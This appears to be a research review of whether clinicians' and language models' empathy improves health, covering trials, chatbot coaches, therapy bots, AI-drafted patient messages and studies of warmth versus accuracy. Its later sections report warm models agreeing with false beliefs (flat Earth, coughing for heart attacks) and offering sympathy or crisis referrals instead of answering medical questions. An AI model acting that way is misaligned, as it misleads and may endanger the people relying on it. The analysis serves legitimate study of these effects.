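Bishop and colleagues also estimate a 97% probability that the training is cost-effective for patients with pain, if a year of life in full health is worth £20,000. This doesn't establish that the training improved patients' health. Patients in the trained practices cost £104 less to treat and gained the equivalent of about four days in full health over six months, but neither difference was statistically significant. The probability is high because both differences favoured the training and it cost only 42p per patient, so even a tiny improvement would justify it.

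### Which effects have causal support

Trials most consistently support an effect on satisfaction, although the training in the British trial didn't raise it. This effect is also the least surprising, for the reasons given above.

The evidence that empathy relieves symptoms is weaker but real. The averages from the two reviews, 0.11 and 0.18, are similar, but the reviews share at least one trial, on osteoarthritis, and each average mixes empathy or health with other things. If these averages are about right, a randomly chosen patient of a more empathic clinician would do better than a randomly chosen patient of another clinician about 53% to 55% of the time, where 50% means no effect. In the British trial, pain scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 for most of the follow-up, so the same effects would amount to 0.25 to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, well short of the one point that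 Bishop and colleagues consider important.

An average can hide a benefit that only some patients get. If one patient in eight had two points less pain and the others gained nothing, the average would also be 0.25. The irritable bowel trial may show something like this, since patients either had adequate relief or didn't, and 18 more in every 100 had it after the long visit than after the nearly silent one. But that was the combined effect of time, confidence and empathy.

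The trials that measured blood pressure, blood sugar and weight don't separate the effect of empathy from the effects of leaflets, coaching and other help. These reviews contain no randomised evidence on survival, and the cohort studies of satisfaction and survival contradict one another.

Whether a small effect is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes to produce. A GP can say "I can understand how difficult this must be for you" in three seconds, which is worth doing if it relieves a little pain for a few patients. The 45-minute visit has the best evidence, but a GP who gave one to every patient would see fewer than a quarter as many people as in ten-minute appointments.

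## Whether empathic replies from models help the people who get them

It should be easier to test whether empathy helps people with a model than with a clinician. A developer can give the same model two sets of instructions and keep everything else the same, while a warm acupuncturist and a cold one differ in many other ways.

To test whether empathic replies help, researchers could build two versions of a chatbot for people with knee pain, only one of which responds to the person's feelings. Both versions should recommend the same exercises, so that better advice can't explain a better result. The participants should have knee pain themselves, because the study tests whether the replies help the people who get them. They should also know that a model is replying. After some weeks, the researchers should measure pain or walking distance, not just ask how empathic the chatbot was.

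### Three exercise coaches

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, came closest to this design. They built three WhatsApp coaches on GPT-4o to get inactive people walking more. All three followed the same agenda, asking every 48 hours how the person had been, whether they had done the planned activity, and how they had felt while doing it. They instructed one coach not to be empathic and the standard coach to express empathy in its own way. The third also had a module that looked for emotional cues, such as "I could have done better", and gave the model descriptions of how health professionals tend to respond to them.

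Participants switched coaches every week for six weeks so that each person would try all three versions twice. Of the 33 people who started, 16 dropped out before trying all three, and the researchers excluded four others, leaving 13. Most were women in their twenties.

Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the EPITOME rubric to 237 conversations and scored the unempathic coach significantly lower on all three components of empathy. But the participants hardly noticed the difference. Their average empathy ratings were 4.62 for the unempathic coach, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the one with the module, and the differences weren't significant. They also rated the unempathic coach slightly higher for usefulness and for relieving stress. One participant said in an interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic".

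| Result | Unempathic | Standard | With empathy module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

The more empathic coaches were associated with larger increases in steps, but the difference between −96 and +99 steps is about two minutes of walking and was far from statistically significant. The step counts were also self-reported. Steps rose over the six weeks whichever coach people had, perhaps because they knew they would be asked about their steps again in two days.

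Two results were statistically significant. The daily change in people's intention to follow the coach's advice (p = 0.031) and in their confidence that they could (p = 0.047) was 0.011 points higher with the module than with the unempathic coach, which would add up to almost half a point over six weeks. But Li and colleagues tested several outcomes and two empathic versions, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. They also report that intention fell by 0.09 points a day with the unempathic coach. That would be 3.8 points over six weeks on a five-point scale, so it is presumably a misprint. If the true figure is 0.009, intention fell slightly with the unempathic coach and held steady with the empathic one.

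Thirteen people are enough to find out that users don't notice a difference the designers consider obvious, or to detect a very large effect. If each person tries every version, a study of this size would reliably detect an average difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. The effects of clinicians' empathy on health seem to be closer to 0.15. A trial comparing two separate groups would need about 1,400 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

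The coach may also have affected whether people dropped out. Of the 18 people who didn't finish, nine had their last conversation with the unempathic coach, six with the standard coach and three with the coach that had the module. If the coach made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in five.

Li and colleagues suggest that people can respond to a warm tone without consciously noticing it. If they are right, a developer who asks users which coach was more empathic could discard a version that was helping them. But the empathic coach also tended to ask more questions, which prolonged conversations, so its effects, if real, may have come from the extra attention. The correlations between coded warmth and people's answers (0.14 to 0.25) could also arise because a good week both gives people good intentions and, when they report it, gives the coach more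 to praise.

### A larger test of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a much larger trial, though of something broader than empathy. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very friendly, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

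People who got the friendlier versions felt more understood and connected, by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. They were also in a slightly better mood just after talking (2.5 points). But after four weeks, their emotional health, measured by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, was no better than that of people who got the colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health was no better either (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

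This null result is much more informative than the one from the British trial of communication training, where patients didn't notice the training. In this trial, people did feel more understood, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a small average benefit to emotional health.

However, the friendlier versions also joked, claimed experiences of their own and tried to build a relationship, and any of these could have cancelled out a benefit from empathy. A frightened patient might also benefit more than these participants, who were a cross-section of the public. Many presumably had little depression to relieve, and some had to discuss politics.

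The model's warmth made less difference to engagement as the trial went on. Participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with friendlier versions were sadder each week when the conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A company that measured success by how many users came back would have counted these effects as a benefit.

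### Therapy chatbots

Some chatbots have improved people's health in trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and users reported trusting Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional.

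The 51% is a before-and-after change, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without Therabot, as can happen when people sign up for a study at their worst. Comparison with a waiting-list group accounts for this, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did.

But the people on the waiting list got nothing, while the others got therapeutic exercises, daily prompts, a chatbot to write to, the hope that comes with treatment, and empathy. Any of these could have helped. The researchers describe such chatbots as combining evidence-based techniques with "nonspecific factors", meaning what different therapies have in common, such as a good relationship with the therapist. To isolate the effect of empathy, they would have needed to compare Therabot with a version that taught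 the same exercises in a neutral tone.

The effect of empathy is also hard to isolate in studies of older chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first trial of Woebot, which predates ChatGPT. After two weeks, students who used Woebot were less depressed than students who only got information, by about 0.44 standard deviations. Li and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that empathy reduces symptoms of depression. But Woebot also taught people to question their negative thoughts and plan activities, which may well account for most of the difference.

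A better comparison gives both groups a chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. This design can separate the value of a specialised chatbot from the value of having any chatbot to talk to. It still can't isolate empathy, because a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT differ in their advice as well as in how kindly they word it.

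### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients will encounter a model's empathy in messages from their own clinic, drafted by a model and checked by a doctor. Researchers have mostly studied how these drafts affect the doctor. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of drafted replies, several of which reported that the drafts were more empathic. To assess how the drafts worked in practice, researchers usually measured their length and how much clinicians edited them. Neither measure shows whether patients got better or took the right medicine.

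Physician's Weekly reported on a pilot in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the model-drafted replies. The time they spent reading and writing messages didn't change.

Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians for *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). They trained models on 144,000 of them and drew test messages from the rest. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the best models reduced the expected editing by 25% to 26%. But one of the researchers, Sarah Preum, says in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes drafts that introduced errors and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, so correcting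 them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

Draft replies to patients can improve more in empathy than in correctness. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from a hospital's own models with those from Epic, a medical records software company. Clinicians preferred the hospital's drafts for 51 messages. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness, and clinicians still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations.

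The most worrying evidence comes from a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, some with deliberate errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one dealt with all of them. Afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were empathetic and 90% that they were trustworthy. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, some of the errors could have had serious consequences for patients.

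The simulation had no blunt drafts for comparison, so we can't tell whether the physicians missed errors because the kind tone led them to trust the drafts. They may have been reading quickly, and might have missed just as many errors in blunt drafts.

### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported that warmer models also make more mistakes. They published the final version in Nature in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

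Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five finished models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, by training them a little further on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

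The warm versions gave more wrong answers on every test. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge, with an estimated average of 7.4. (The article's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

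Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and concise. These cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, had probably made the warm models worse.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that this was the wrong control. They fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both papers used.

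| Test | Llama, unchanged | Llama, warm | Qwen, unchanged | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, unchanged | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the unchanged replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from training on conversations that don't resemble the test questions. This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the whole loss. However, the two averages are nearly equal only when DeepSeek is included. Without it, they are 5.0 points for the unchanged replies and 6.2 for the warm ones.

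The results from the two controls are compatible. Further training on old chat replies may lower accuracy, while training on short, direct answers may preserve it because such answers score well on the tests. In that case, a cold control would make warmth look worse than it is. Settling this would require training the same models on warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same conversations, and neither team used all three.

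Shi and colleagues also trained models on examples on the same subjects as the tests, and the warm versions then lost almost nothing on these three tests. But this training hardly made the models more empathic. On a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o, empathy rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, and fell by 0.39 for Qwen. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether greater empathy lowers test scores. The warm versions did worse, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure.

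Their experiments with prompts are more useful here, because telling a model to be warm involves no training and so can't damage it in the way they describe. These are the results for Llama with six instructions.

| Instruction | Empathy (1–5) | Medical questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and unemotional | 3.47 | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Be friendly | 3.75 | 56.0% | 74.4% |
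| Be warm and supportive | 4.04 | 53.0% | 73.7% |
| Put emotional connection first | 4.69 | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Talk like the user's closest friend | 4.67 | 42.6% | 57.9% |
| Put accuracy first, then warmth | 3.78 | 58.6% | 79.9% |

Ibrahim and colleagues used the "closest friend" instruction to produce their warm replies. It raised Llama's empathy score by 1.2 points and lowered its accuracy on medical questions by 12 points. With the same instruction, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2 points on those questions. But the last row shows that Llama could become slightly more empathic and more accurate at once. Warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a developer who simply picks the version with the highest empathy score may well get more wrong answers.

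Rewarding empathy directly had a similar result in one training run on a small model. Shi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with rewards mainly for empathy, and its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, though it did slightly better on medical questions.

The claim that warmth makes models more sycophantic remains largely unanswered. In Shi and colleagues' test, the original Llama already agreed with the user about 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate. Ibrahim and colleagues' test left far more room for an increase. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at being warm without being sycophantic.

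### When a kind reply is wrong

Some replies sound kind partly because they are wrong. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who felt down said the Earth was flat, and a warm model's reply offered sympathy and agreed with the claim. In a medical example from the Oxford Internet Institute, most models' replies rejected the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model's reply called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. A rater who didn't know the facts might give either warm reply a high score for empathy, since being contradicted rarely feels supportive.

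Models can also offer sympathy instead of an answer. Shi and colleagues added a sentence expressing emotion, such as feeling lost and in despair, to medical questions. When the sentence came after the question, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 17%, and the model sometimes recommended crisis support instead of answering. A judge told to score empathy separately from correctness, as theirs was, could still give such a reply a high empathy score.

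Finally, warmth could make people more likely to act on a model's answers. Suppose that a plain model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and that people act on half of its answers. They act on 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a warm version gets 27 wrong, in line with the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and people act on 55% of its answers, they act on about 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The extra persuasion offsets the lost accuracy, so people act on about as many right answers as before, but on 50% more wrong ones. If the warm version were as accurate as the plain one, people would act on 44 right answers and 11 wrong ones, which might be worthwhile unless the wrong ones were dangerous.

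The evidence for that increase in persuasion is only indirect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's reliance on the friendlier versions, which included acting on their advice, was 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, although people didn't find those versions any more helpful. The coach with the empathy module may have strengthened people's intention to follow its advice, which is good if the advice is sound, such as to take a walk. The patients who rated replies from the German question site scored ChatGPT's potentially harmful answers as highly as its safe ones, so they might not have noticed a mistake.

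None of these studies varied both tone and correctness. Researchers could do so by writing each reply in four versions (right or wrong, warm or plain), randomly assigning readers to one, and asking what they would do next. They could run the same experiment with doctors who check drafts, to see whether a warm opening sentence makes them less likely to notice a wrong dose later in the reply.
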